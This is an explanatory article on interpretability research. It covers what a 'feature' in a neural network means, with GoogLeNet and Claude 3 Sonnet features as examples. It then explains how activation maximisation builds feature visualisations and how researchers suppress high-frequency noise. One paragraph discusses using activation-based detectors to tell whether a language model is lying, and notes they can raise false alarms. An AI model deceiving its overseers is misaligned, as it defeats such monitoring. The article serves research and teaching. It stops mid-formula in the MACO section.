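# What is a "feature" in a neural network? Feature visualisation, activation maximisation and the problem of definition

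## What do researchers loosely mean by a feature?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers called weights, which nobody sets by hand. Designers fix the arithmetic, and a training procedure adjusts the weights until the program's outputs match a large set of examples. The finished network may sort photographs or write prose, but its weights have no labels explaining what they do. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what a network has learned and how it arrives at its outputs. Researchers in this field usually call what they find inside a network "features". Loosely, a feature is a property of the input that some part of the network responds to, such as a curve at a certain angle, a dog's head or the subject of a paragraph.

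"Some part of the network" and "responds" are easiest to explain using a specific network. Researchers who study image models have often studied GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, which a team from Google and two universities built in 2014.

### GoogLeNet and ImageNet

GoogLeNet is a classifier that scores a photograph against 1,000 categories. Its training pictures came from ImageNet, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as over 14 million images, hand-labelled across more than 20,000 categories. A yearly contest used a subset of 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. It began in 2010 and drew entrants from more than fifty institutions, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). An answer counted as correct if the right category was among the classifier's five best guesses. By that measure,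 the winner's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 16.4% in 2012.

Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014), in *Going deeper with convolutions*, lowered the error rate to 6.67% with GoogLeNet by averaging the predictions of seven copies of the network over 144 croppings of each picture. One copy with one cropping was wrong 10.07% of the time. The winning error had fallen to 2.25% by 2017, when the organisers retired the classification contest, so GoogLeNet is a weak classifier by current standards. It matters here because Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) took most of the examples in *Zoom In* from it, after what they describe as thousands of hours of studying individual neurons.

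The categories are narrow enough that Siberian husky and Eskimo dog are separate answers. About a hundred of the categories are kinds of dog, which may partly explain why so many of the units that researchers describe relate to dogs.

### Layers, neurons and channels

GoogLeNet's input is a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. The network transforms these numbers in stages, called layers, and each layer works on the output of the one before. It has 22 layers with weights, about 6.8 million weights in total.

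Most of the layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer contains a set of filters, and a filter is a small block of weights that covers one patch of the layer's input at a time. At each position the network multiplies the numbers in the patch by the filter's weights, adds up the products, adds a constant, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative:

activation = max(0, *w* · *p* + *b*)

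Here *p* is the list of numbers in the patch, *w* the filter's weights and *b* the constant. The result is called an activation. It is large when the patch matches the pattern in the filter's weights and zero when the match is poor. The filter then moves to the next position and the network repeats the calculation with the same weights. Saying that a filter "responds" to a certain kind of thing means only that its activation goes up when that kind of thing is in the input.

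The layer that Szegedy and colleagues label 4a, roughly halfway through the network, outputs a grid of 14 by 14 positions with 512 numbers at each position. (Strictly, 4a is a small group of layers that applies filters of several sizes side by side and stacks their outputs.) Each number is the activation of one neuron. The 196 neurons that share a filter, one at each position, make up a channel, so layer 4a has 512 channels and 100,352 neurons. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article that set much of the vocabulary for this work, writes a neuron as layer[x, y, z] and a channel as layer[:, :, z], where x and y give the position and z the channel. Researchers often blur this distinction. When they discuss "neuron 3b:379", they usually mean channel 379 of layer 3b, at whatever position it is active.

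The grid shrinks through the network from 112 positions across to 56, 28, 14 and finally 7, and each position comes to depend on a larger part of the picture. A filter in a middle layer combines the activations of earlier channels rather than pixels, so complicated patterns can build on simple ones. Olah and colleagues describe units for circles that draw on units for curves, and units for dog heads that draw on units for eyes, snouts, fur and tongues.

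At the end, GoogLeNet averages each of the last 1,024 channels over its grid and forms 1,000 weighted sums of the results, one for each category. These sums are the class logits. *Feature Visualization* suggests reading a logit as the evidence for its class. A last step, softmax, turns the logits *z* into probabilities that add up to one:

probability of class *k* = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

The probability of a class depends on all 1,000 logits, so "Siberian husky" can become more probable because the logit for "Eskimo dog" fell, with no new evidence for a husky. Interpretability researchers ask the same sort of question about neurons, channels and class logits, and "unit" is a convenient word for any of them.

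Researchers also describe a layer's activations geometrically, as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per activation. This is the layer's activation space. For the whole of layer 4a it has 100,352 dimensions, but researchers often look at one grid position at a time, which leaves 512. Each picture produces a point in this space, and each neuron is one of the axes. The space has many more directions than axes. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, such as two parts of one and one part of another, and a picture can score high or low along it just as it can on a single neuron. The part of the network that responds to a property might therefore be a combination of neurons rather than a single one.

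### A curve, a dog's head and a topic

In layer 3b of GoogLeNet, Olah and colleagues found a family of channels that activate when a curved line or boundary with a radius of around 60 pixels passes through a patch of the image. Each channel responds to a different orientation of the curve. Deeper in the network, they found a unit that activates for a dog's head whichever way the dog is facing. Both emerged without anyone designing them, from training that scored GoogLeNet only on its category answers, and no category is called "curve". *Curve Detectors*, a companion article about the 3b channels, calls their existence surprising for this reason.

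In a language model, the relevant properties of the input are properties of text. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list of activations for every token. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) re-examines a 2024 study by the AI company Anthropic of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. The study's features include one for transit infrastructure, one for the Golden Gate Bridge and a more abstract one for sycophantic praise. Many of the features responded to the same subject in several languages, and in pictures as well as text. The features were directions in activation space rather than individual neurons, and the Anthropic team found them with the help of a second network trained for the purpose.

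In its loose sense, "feature" can refer to many different kinds of things. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) want the term to cover curves, dog heads, famous people, emotions, geographic regions and, in language models, the difference between singular and plural.

### Two older meanings

The word had earlier careers in machine learning and in neuroscience, and they left it with two meanings that do not quite fit together.

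In machine learning, a feature was (and in much of the field still is) a number that an engineer chooses to compute from raw data and feed to a classifier. It might be the applicant's income for a loan application, or the strength of vertical stripes in each corner of a photograph. *Introduction to Computer Vision* lists the 2010 contest winner as "pre-deep-learning features". Szegedy and colleagues contrast an earlier vision model, which used fixed Gabor filters (templates for stripes of a given width and orientation), with their own network, GoogLeNet, in which training sets every filter.

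In visual neuroscience, a feature is something in the stimulus, such as an edge at a certain tilt. Neuroscientists record from a cell in an animal's visual system while they show it pictures, and they describe the cell by its receptive field. This is the region of the visual field where a stimulus changes the cell's firing and, more loosely, the kind of stimulus that does so. Interpretability researchers also borrowed methods from neuroscience. Olah and colleagues note that several of their tests on curve channels, including drawing artificial curves and measuring the response, are classic methods of visual neuroscience.

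Engineers use "feature" to mean a number inside the machine, while neuroscientists use it to mean something in front of the eye. People writing about neural networks use the word both ways, often without saying which they mean.

### The property, the part that responds, and the label

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, think this double use of "feature" causes confusion, and they offer a distinction from the philosophy of mind to clear it up. A representation has a vehicle, the internal state that carries the information, and a content, what that state is about. A direction in activation space is a vehicle, and its content might be a curve, the Golden Gate Bridge or positive sentiment. Someone who asks "what features does this model have?" might want to know which properties of the world the model represents or which of its internal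 parts represent them, and these two questions call for different experiments.

Recent authors distinguish a pattern in the input from the structure inside the network that encodes it, but they disagree about which to call a feature. In *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026), the feature is the pattern in the input, the direction that encodes it is a "feature vector", and the strength with which it is present is a "feature activation". In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead call the unit of information a "concept" and use "feature" for the corresponding structure in activation space. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things inside the network that researchers call features, including neurons, directions and components of circuits (small connected subnetworks), and attributes the ambiguity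 to genuine disagreement about the right level of analysis.

Besides the vehicle and the content, there is the label, which is the word or phrase that a person or another model attaches to the pair. In GoogLeNet, for example, the vehicle is channel 3b:379, the content is a curved boundary at a particular orientation, and the label is "curve detector". Many of the photographs that activate this channel most strongly show clocks, and *Curve Detectors* points out that someone who looked only at those photographs might conclude that the channel detects clocks. The channel and its response to round edges would be the same, but the label would be wrong, even though the photographs seem to support it.

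A feature can also lack a label. Olah and colleagues found initially puzzling channels that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and smooth texture on the other, which seems to help find the edges of objects against a blurred background. They had to coin a name for these channels, "high-low frequency detectors", although both the channels and the property they detect existed before the name. Barez and colleagues go further and allow for concepts that have no natural description in human language.

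Labels are a bigger worry in language models, which have too many candidate features for people to name. As Ronge and colleagues explain, Anthropic has a second language model read passages on which a feature is active and write a description. The description doesn't take into account how the feature affects the model's output, and some Anthropic researchers have advised treating such descriptions as hypotheses. The "coffee" feature that gives Ronge and colleagues' paper its title shows why, since it activates on coffins, which have little in common with coffee beyond the first four letters of the word. The "transit infrastructure" feature is a milder case. When the Anthropic team forced it to five times its maximum activation and asked Claude for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, Claude's answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge". That fits the label, but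 the label "bridges" would fit at least as well.

Some disputes that seem to be about networks are partly about which of the three is in question. Olah and colleagues complain that people lack clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector that is highly correlated with an object. Two researchers can agree on the unit, and on every photograph that activates it, and still disagree about which property it detects. When a single unit responds to several unrelated properties, as "polysemantic" neurons do, no single label can be right.

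### Why the question matters

Any claim about what a network represents is a claim that some part of it responds to some property, so if it is unclear what a feature is, the claim is unclear too. This problem is plainest for people who want to understand a network completely. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares that task to reverse engineering a computer program without its source code. A line such as "y = x + 5" means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for. Similarly, each weight in a network describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, and nobody can interpret it without knowing what the two activations stand for. Olah thinks this kind of reverse engineering can succeed only if activations divide into pieces that people can understand separately. Not everyone expects them to. When Olah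 and colleagues wrote in 2020, many researchers took meaningful neurons for granted, while others suspected that the reported cases were mistakes, or that image networks relied mainly on texture and on patterns too faint for people to see.

Claims about what a language model believes, or whether it is lying, depend just as much on features. Williams and colleagues report that in 2023 Azaria and Mitchell used a language model's activations to tell whether a statement was true, and described this as extracting the model's "internal belief". Two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, replied that such readings generalised poorly to new statements, and that a state which carries information is not a belief unless the system also uses it. The two sides disagreed about which property the readings tracked and whether "belief" was a fair label for it, not about whether there was something in the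 activations to find. A developer who relies on a component labelled "deception" to catch a misbehaving model has the same problem, with more at risk. Barez and colleagues note that such a detector may raise a false alarm, and that finding out requires targeted interventions on the model.

The researchers who made "feature" central to this work have openly said that they cannot define it to their own satisfaction. In June 2022 Olah called defining it "surprisingly hard". Three months later Elhage and colleagues, including Olah, called it "quite challenging" and offered three working definitions.

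## How is an input made that maximally activates a neuron, a channel or a class?

Even without an agreed definition of a feature, researchers can look for the input that makes a given unit's activation as large as possible. They can run a collection of photographs through the network and keep those that activate the unit most, or they can build an input from scratch, using the network to calculate how each pixel should change to increase the activation. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) proposed the second method and called it activation maximisation. Researchers usually call the resulting images feature visualisations.

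### The search, step by step

Write *f*(*x*) for the unit's activation when the network's input is *x*. The target is the input

*x*∗ = argmax *f*(*x*)

where "argmax" means the *x* for which *f* is largest. The network has finished training, and its weights stay frozen from here on. The search then runs as follows:

1. Fill the input with random numbers. For an image network, this gives a picture of noise.
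2. Run the network on the input and note the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient, which lists, for every number in the input, how fast the activation would change if that number went up slightly.
4. Change every number a little, in proportion to its entry in the gradient.
5. Return to step 2. Stop when the activation hardly rises any more, when it passes a chosen level, or after a fixed number of rounds.

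As a formula, step 4 is

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + ε · ∂*f*(*x*ₜ)/∂*x*ₜ

where ε is the step size, which researchers choose by trial and error.

For GoogLeNet the gradient has 150,528 entries, one for each colour value of each pixel. Backpropagation, the algorithm that makes training practical, computes them all in a single pass backwards through the layers, whereas nudging one value at a time would take 150,528 runs of the network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, point out that the method is close to training. The difference is that it changes the picture and keeps the weights fixed, whereas training changes the weights.

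*Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) still starts from the same objective and update rule. It applies them to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer, a newer design that cuts a picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer. It takes 1,000 steps per image, compared with 2,560 in *Feature Visualization*. On a deep network, the objective and update rule alone tend to produce an image that still looks like noise, so nearly everyone adds constraints.

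### A unit with two inputs

A made-up unit, small enough to solve by hand, shows what the search does. It takes two numbers, and its weights are *w* = (3, 4):

*f*(*x*) = max(0, 3*x*₁ + 4*x*₂)

Suppose the input *x* has length at most 1, so that *x*₁² + *x*₂² ≤ 1. The weighted sum equals the length of *w* times the length of *x* times the cosine of the angle between them. Since *w* has length 5, the activation cannot exceed 5, and it reaches 5 only if *x* has length 1 and points the same way as *w*. That input is (0.6, 0.8), which gives 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5.

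Gradient ascent finds the same input without the geometric argument. Wherever the activation is positive, the gradient is (3, 4). From (1, 0), where the activation is 3, a step with ε = 0.1 leads to (1.3, 0.4). This is too long, and rescaling it to length 1 gives (0.96, 0.29), with an activation of 4.04. The next two steps raise the activation to 4.56 and then 4.80, as the input turns towards (0.6, 0.8).

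Without the limit on length, the search would still find the right direction, but there would be no best input, because the activation would keep growing with length. The input (6, 8) would give an activation of 50, and (60, 80) would give 500. Erhan and colleagues dealt with this by rescaling the picture after every step to the average length of the training pictures. Another solution is to penalise length by maximising *f*(*x*) − λ‖*x*‖², where ‖*x*‖ is the length of *x* and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the example, the best input then has length 5/(2λ) and still points along (0.6, 0.8), so λ = 2.5 gives the same answer as the limit did.

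In the same example, a search that starts at (−1, 0) cannot move from there. The weighted sum is −3, so the activation is 0 and stays 0 after any small change to the input, which means the gradient is zero. Maximising the weighted sum itself, before the network replaces negative values with zero, avoids this problem. Erhan and colleagues also maximised the sum, although their networks used a different function in place of the cut-off at zero.

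A unit in the first layer needs no search, because the input that activates it most is a scaled copy of its own filter. Search becomes useful in deeper layers, where a unit's weights apply to the outputs of other units, so nobody can read the best input directly from the weights.

### Why the search finds only a local maximum

A gradient describes only how the activation changes near the current input. The activation of a deep unit can have many separate peaks, and the search climbs whichever one lies uphill from its starting point. For example, a unit might output the larger of 3*x*₁ and 4*x*₂, where the input again has a length of at most 1. (Many image networks contain layers that take a maximum in this way.) At (1, 0) the activation is 3 and every small permitted move lowers it, so a search that starts there never reaches (0, 1), where the activation is 4.

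Erhan and colleagues checked how much the starting picture mattered by running the search from nine different random pictures for each unit. Their networks were small by later standards and were trained on either 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits or 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural photographs. To their surprise, most starts led to roughly the same pattern and similar activations. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, the search no longer settled on a single pattern, and they suspected that the earlier agreement came from the simplicity of the data.

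Nguyen and colleagues report that in later work, too, searches from different random images often end in similar images. This is weaker evidence for a single maximum than it may seem, because the starting images are all noise and may all lead to the same local maximum even if higher ones exist elsewhere.

In practice the search may not reach even a local maximum. *Feature Visualization* notes that the result seems to keep improving as the number of steps grows exponentially, which suggests that the search is still making very slow progress. A published visualisation is best thought of as the input the search had reached when somebody stopped it, with a very high activation.

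### Neurons, channels and directions

In this procedure, *f* can be any number that depends smoothly enough on the input, not just the activation of one neuron. *Feature Visualization* lists five common choices.

| Objective | The number to maximise |
|---|---|
| Neuron | activation of channel *z* at one position (*x*, *y*) |
| Channel | sum of channel *z*'s activations over all positions |
| Whole layer | sum of the squares of all the layer's activations |
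| Class logit | score for class *k* before softmax |
| Class probability | probability of class *k* after softmax |

A neuron in an early or middle layer depends on one patch of the picture. The gradient is zero everywhere else, so a pattern develops only in that patch. The channel objective rewards the same pattern at every position and tends to cover the picture with copies of it. *Feature Visualization* used channels for most of its images. *Learned Features*, a textbook chapter on the method, explains that channels are more practical because networks often contain millions of neurons, whereas GoogLeNet has only a little over 5,000 channels in the nine layers that people usually visualise. The *Feature Visualization* appendix still recommends looking at single neurons from layer 4c onwards, where the patterns become complex, and mentions one that responds to dogs on leashes.

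The search can also minimise an activation. In *Learned Features*, the image that maximises channel 484 of layer 4d contains wheels. Minimising the same channel, before negative values are cut off at zero, gives an image that seems to contain eyes, which would be hard to predict from the wheels.

A direction in activation space can serve as an objective too. *Probing the Probes* (2025) takes directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" or "horse" and maximises

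(*a*(*x*) · *v*) / ‖*a*(*x*)‖

where *a*(*x*) is the list of a layer's activations and *v* is the direction. Dividing by the length of *a*(*x*) means that an image gains nothing by raising all the activations together. It has to make the activations point along *v*. *SALVE* (2025) does the same kind of search for the latents of a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites activations as sums of a few learned directions. The method is therefore neutral about what a feature is. It produces an image for whatever a researcher nominates, whether or not that thing is a sensible unit to study.

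### DeepDream

The whole-layer objective became famous outside research through *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015). The method started from an ordinary photograph instead of noise and changed it to strengthen whatever a chosen layer was already responding to.

Existing responses grow because the objective squares each activation. The derivative of *a*² is 2*a*, so when the picture is updated, the gradient of a neuron with activation 10 gets a weight of 20, while that of a neuron with activation 1 gets a weight of 2. If part of a cloud weakly activates neurons that respond to birds, the first step makes it slightly more bird-like. Those neurons then get more weight at the next step, and eventually a detailed bird appears in the sky. Early layers produced strokes and simple ornaments, and later layers produced whole objects. Animals appeared throughout the images because the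 network had learned mostly from pictures of animals.

Google released the code as DeepDream, and Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) reports that it grew into a small art movement. A DeepDream image shows what a layer as a whole can amplify, but it mixes hundreds of channels and depends heavily on the starting photograph, so it reveals little about what any one channel detects.

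### Logit or probability?

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) were, to their knowledge, the first to apply the method to convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet. A classifier is convenient because its designers know which output belongs to which class. Earlier researchers had used a network that learned without labels, so they needed a separate set of labelled pictures to find the right neuron.

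Simonyan and colleagues maximised the class logit minus a penalty on the image's L2 norm. They started from an all-zero image, which represented the average training image for their network, and added that average back at the end. The results were ghostly but recognisable, and often showed several aspects of a class in the same image.

It may seem odd to maximise the logit when the network's actual answer is a probability. Their reason was that softmax makes classes compete. Suppose there are only two classes, with logits 2 and 1. The probability of the first is

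exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(1)) ≈ 0.73

Lowering the second logit by 3, to −2, while keeping the first at 2 raises the probability of the first class to 0.98, although the evidence for that class has not changed. Raising the first logit from 2 to 5 would have had the same effect, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An image that maximises a probability may therefore score highly because it contains evidence against the other classes. Simonyan and colleagues tried maximising probabilities and found the images less clear, which they took as confirmation of this.

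*Feature Visualization* also reports better images from logits, but raises another possibility: softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* (2016) spells out how that could happen. If *s*ₖ is the probability of class *k* and *z*ₖ its logit, the gradient of the probability is

∂*s*ₖ/∂*x* = *s*ₖ · (∂*z*ₖ/∂*x* − Σⱼ *s*ⱼ ∂*z*ⱼ/∂*x*)

The bracket compares the rise of the chosen logit with the probability-weighted average rise of all the logits. The factor *s*ₖ in front of it shrinks each step when the chosen class has a low probability. At the start of a search among 1,000 classes, that probability might be 0.001. Each step is then a thousand times smaller than the bracket alone would make it, and the search hardly moves.

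Maximising the logarithm of the probability removes this factor and leaves the bracket unchanged. Each step has the same direction as before and still rewards suppressing rival classes. If the logarithm works well where the plain probability fails, competition between classes cannot fully explain the failure. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* found that the logarithm worked well, but *Feature Visualization* tried an equivalent trick and found it no better than the raw probability.

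The two results are hard to compare. *Plug & Play Generative Networks* combined the objective with a learned model of realistic images, and *Feature Visualization* says that probabilities become a sound objective under that kind of strong constraint. *Feature Visualization* also used the Adam optimiser, which adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradient. Tiny gradients may therefore have done less harm there, and removing the factor would then have made little difference. Neither explanation has been ruled out, and both could be true.

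Nguyen and colleagues note that maximising the logit for "hartebeest", an African antelope, is likely to produce an image that also strongly activates "impala", sometimes more strongly than "hartebeest". The image shows what raises the "hartebeest" logit, but not what distinguishes the two animals. To show the difference, it is better to make the classes compete, either by maximising the probability of "hartebeest" or by raising its logit while lowering that of "impala". Zhu and Cangelosi still chose logits in 2025, for the reason that Simonyan and colleagues gave.

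### Why make an image instead of finding one?

Searching a dataset is easier. It needs no gradients, and every result is a real picture. But Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties. A researcher has to decide how many of the top pictures to keep and then work out what they have in common. And often only part of a picture causes the activation, but the search doesn't show which part.

Nguyen and colleagues add that a search requires testing every unit on a large set of images, and that the set may not contain the most informative image. They illustrate the problem of identifying which part of an image activates a unit with a photograph of a bird on a branch. If the photograph activates a unit strongly, the unit may be responding to the bird or to the branch. More photographs will not show which one it is if birds and branches nearly always appear together.

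*Feature Visualization* claims that synthesis separates the causes of an activation from things that merely accompany them. In its examples, from layer 4a of GoogLeNet, the photographs that most activate unit 6 show baseballs, while the synthetic image shows stripes like the stitching on a ball. For unit 240, the photographs show animal faces and the synthetic image suggests snouts.

A photograph contains a whole scene, even if the unit responds to only part of it. A synthetic image starts as noise and changes only in ways that the gradient favours, so optimisation should not add patterns that make no difference to the activation.

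Nguyen and colleagues synthesised images that would lead a captioning network to output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and the images showed branches but no birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph of a bird on a branch, and the network still described one. A search through photographs with that caption would mostly have turned up birds, so the fault would have been easy to miss. The test with the edited photograph matters as much as the synthetic images, because it showed that the network makes the same mistake on a nearly ordinary photograph.

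"Cause" here only means something that raises the score, though. When Mordvintsev and colleagues synthesised images of dumbbells, the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, presumably because the training photographs so often showed someone lifting one. Arms are not part of a dumbbell, but including them raised the score. Synthesis can reveal that a network relies on a coincidence in its training data, but it does not remove the coincidence from the image.

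The claim also assumes that the gradient alone decides what appears, but the constraints that make an image legible also affect its contents. A cause in the image helps only if people can recognise it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, found no substantial advantage for synthetic images over natural ones.

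*Feature Visualization* acknowledges that dataset search can show what activates a unit moderately or weakly, while optimisation generally gives one extreme example. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that both methods are biased as usually practised. If a researcher keeps every photograph above some level of activation, most of them will tend to lie just above it, and a small change in the level can replace many of them. Activation maximisation is biased towards a "super-stimulus" that activates the unit more than almost all natural images do and may look like none of them.

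## Why does plain optimisation produce noise, and what do the remedies add?

Without constraints, optimisation on a deep network produces an image full of speckle and tiny repeated patterns. Tuning the step size does not remove them, according to *Feature Visualization*. Optimising for a long time reveals some of what the unit detects, but the speckle still dominates.

Researchers call these patterns high-frequency noise. Any picture is a sum of waves, and a wave's frequency is the number of times it rises and falls across the picture. Low-frequency waves make up broad areas of light and dark, while the highest-frequency waves alternate from one pixel to the next.

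### Where the noise comes from

Plain optimisation produces noise partly because the input has so many pixels. Suppose a unit's activation changes by only 0.001 when one colour value moves by one of its 256 brightness levels. Moving all 150,528 colour values of GoogLeNet's input by one level, each in the direction that raises the activation, then adds about 150 to it, though the image looks the same to a person. The objective also doesn't favour similar changes in neighbouring pixels, so the combined changes tend to look like speckle.

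The same arithmetic lies behind adversarial examples, which are ordinary pictures changed too faintly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. *Feature Visualization* describes these examples and the noise from plain optimisation as closely related. In support of this, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that training a network to withstand such changes makes it possible to visualise directly what it has learned. This does not help to visualise an existing network, because robust training produces a different network with different features.

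The network's architecture also adds noise. Many convolutional layers shrink the grid by applying their filters only at every second position, a spacing called a stride of 2. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains how this affects the gradient. Along one row, filters three pixels wide with a stride of 2 cover pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixel 3 lies in two of these windows and pixel 4 in only one. The gradient for a pixel adds up a contribution from every window that contains it, so pixel 3 tends to get about twice as much as pixel 4, whatever the picture shows. In two dimensions, the imbalances along rows and columns multiply, so some pixels get four times as many contributions as others. This gives the gradient a checkerboard pattern, which the search adds to the picture. GoogLeNet's first layer has filters seven pixels wide and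 a stride of 2, so a pixel there lies in anything from 9 to 16 windows.

Max pooling also shrinks the grid, by keeping only the largest activation in each small window. During backpropagation, the whole gradient goes to the position of that activation, whereas average pooling spreads it evenly across the window. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional classifier. The share of high frequencies in the gradient jumped at each max-pooling step and fell when they replaced max pooling with average pooling. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar trend, so at least this part of the noise cannot come from training.

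Strides and pooling cannot fully explain the noise. A standard vision transformer has no max pooling, and its patches do not overlap. Yet *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) reports that pictures optimised for one had far more high-frequency energy than photographs. *Feature Visualization* also says that nobody fully understands why these high-frequency patterns form.

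"Noise" may not be the right word. An essay from the research project Explainable Intelligent Systems uses the word "patterns" instead, because a network may use fine detail that people overlook, and nobody has conclusively shown that it doesn't. Muzellec and colleagues offer some evidence against this possibility. When they removed the high frequencies from a gradient, it still predicted the effect of small changes to a photograph almost as well as before. This result covers only small changes to real photographs, so a unit could still respond strongly to fine patterns that photographs rarely contain.

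### Penalties, blurring and random transformations

Many remedies change the objective to

*f*(*x*) − λ*R*(*x*)

where the regulariser *R* is large for pictures that the researcher considers unnatural and λ sets its strength. Penalising the length of *x* does little about speckle, because a smooth picture and a speckled one can have the same length. The penalty has to compare neighbouring pixels.

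Total variation penalises the differences between neighbouring pixels by adding them up. In a common variant, each difference is squared first. For a row of four pixels, this gives the alternating pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 a penalty of 3, the sharp edge 0, 0, 1, 1 a penalty of 1, and the gentle ramp 0, ⅓, ⅔, 1 a penalty of ⅓. The penalty therefore discourages speckle, but it also favours gentle ramps over sharp edges. Blurring the picture slightly after every step has much the same effect and the same drawback, since edges are also made of high frequencies. A bilateral filter, which blurs except at edges, helps a little. These penalties are old but still in use. *SALVE* combined total variation and a length penalty with random transformations in 2025.

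Random transformations shift, rotate or rescale the picture slightly before each step, so the search maximises the average activation over many versions of it. If a unit's weights alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, stripes one pixel wide can match them perfectly, but a shift of one pixel puts every bright stripe on a negative weight. Averaged over shifts, the stripes add nothing to the activation. A dog's snout, however, activates a snout detector about as strongly after the same shift. Shifting also moves the checkerboard in the gradient relative to the picture, so it partly cancels out, as Odena and colleagues noticed in DeepDream.

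The transformations also average out any real preference for fine or exactly placed detail. In FlexiViT, a vision transformer, Fel and colleagues found that images made by the 2017 method reached an average class logit of 12.4 without transformations and 3.22 with them. They also report that deeper networks need more and larger transformations, and that no number of them was enough for the newest architectures.

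### A learned model of pictures

Handwritten rules describe natural pictures badly, so Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a second network to supply the description. Their generator *G* takes a list of numbers *y*, called a code, and outputs a picture *G*(*y*). Its training rewarded it for reconstructing ImageNet photographs from the activations of a classifier called CaffeNet, and for pictures that another network could not tell from real photographs. With both the generator and the network under study frozen, they searched for the code that maximises

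*f*(*G*(*y*)) − λ‖*y*‖

The gradient passes back through the network under study, the picture and the generator to the code. The search can reach only pictures the generator can produce, and these mostly exclude speckle.

The images were the most realistic produced by activation maximisation up to that point. They were best for CaffeNet, the network whose activations the generator was trained to invert, worse for GoogLeNet and worst for ResNet50. The generator also produced poor human and animal faces. If a unit detects something the generator cannot produce, the search will not find an image of it.

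### Changing the path instead of the objective

*Feature Visualization* relies mainly on a technique called preconditioning, which leaves the objective alone and changes the coordinates in which the search takes its steps. Imagine a picture of just two pixels, *x*₁ and *x*₂. Instead of storing them directly, store *u*, the brightness they share, and *v*, the difference between them:

*x*₁ = 3*u* + *v*
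*x*₂ = 3*u* − *v*

The factor 3 reflects the tendency of neighbouring pixels in photographs to have similar values. Suppose the activation is simply *x*₁. An ordinary step of size ε raises *x*₁ by ε and leaves *x*₂ unchanged. In the new coordinates the gradient is 3 for *u* and 1 for *v*, so a step adds 3ε to *u* and ε to *v*. That raises *x*₁ by 10ε and *x*₂ by 8ε. The two pixels brighten almost together, although the activation depends on only one of them. The change of coordinates doesn't affect which pictures are available or what activation each one produces, so the best picture is still the same.

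The method describes a full picture by the strengths of the waves that make it up, which are called the Fourier basis. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so the method scales the waves to give all frequencies equal energy in typical photographs. A step of a given size then changes broad shapes far more than fine detail. The method also measures how red, green and blue vary together in the training pictures and removes that correlation.

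It is unclear whether preconditioning counts as a regulariser. It doesn't move the highest maxima of the objective, but it may lead the optimisation towards a different one. Since the optimisation never seems to converge, preconditioning may only speed it up. But it reduces high-frequency patterns even without any other remedy. Whether it regularises or only speeds up the optimisation matters less in practice than it seems to, because the image reached before convergence depends largely on the path taken.

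### The 2017 recipe

In *Feature Visualization*, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert combined preconditioning with random transformations. They ran 2,560 steps in the decorrelated Fourier basis, using the Adam optimiser with a learning rate (its step size) of 0.05. At each step the program transformed the picture as follows before computing the gradient:

1. Pad it by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges.
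2. Shift it at random by up to 16 pixels, which researchers call jitter.
3. Scale it by a factor drawn from 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 and 1.05.
4. Rotate it by a random whole number of degrees between −5 and 5.
5. Shift it again by up to 8 pixels.
6. Crop the padding.

Most of the well-known GoogLeNet images came from this recipe, and later researchers generally use some version of it as their baseline. It uses statistics of real photographs to scale the frequencies and colours, but has no learned model of pictures.

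### MACO

The recipe works poorly on large modern networks. Fel and colleagues attribute this to high frequencies that get through in spite of the scaling, and their method, magnitude-constrained optimisation or MACO, removes the opportunity. A wave in a picture has a magnitude, which is how strong it is, and a phase, which is where its crests fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and never changes it. The search adjusts only the phases:

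maximise *f*(*x*) over φ, where *x* is the picture with magnitudes *r* and phases φ

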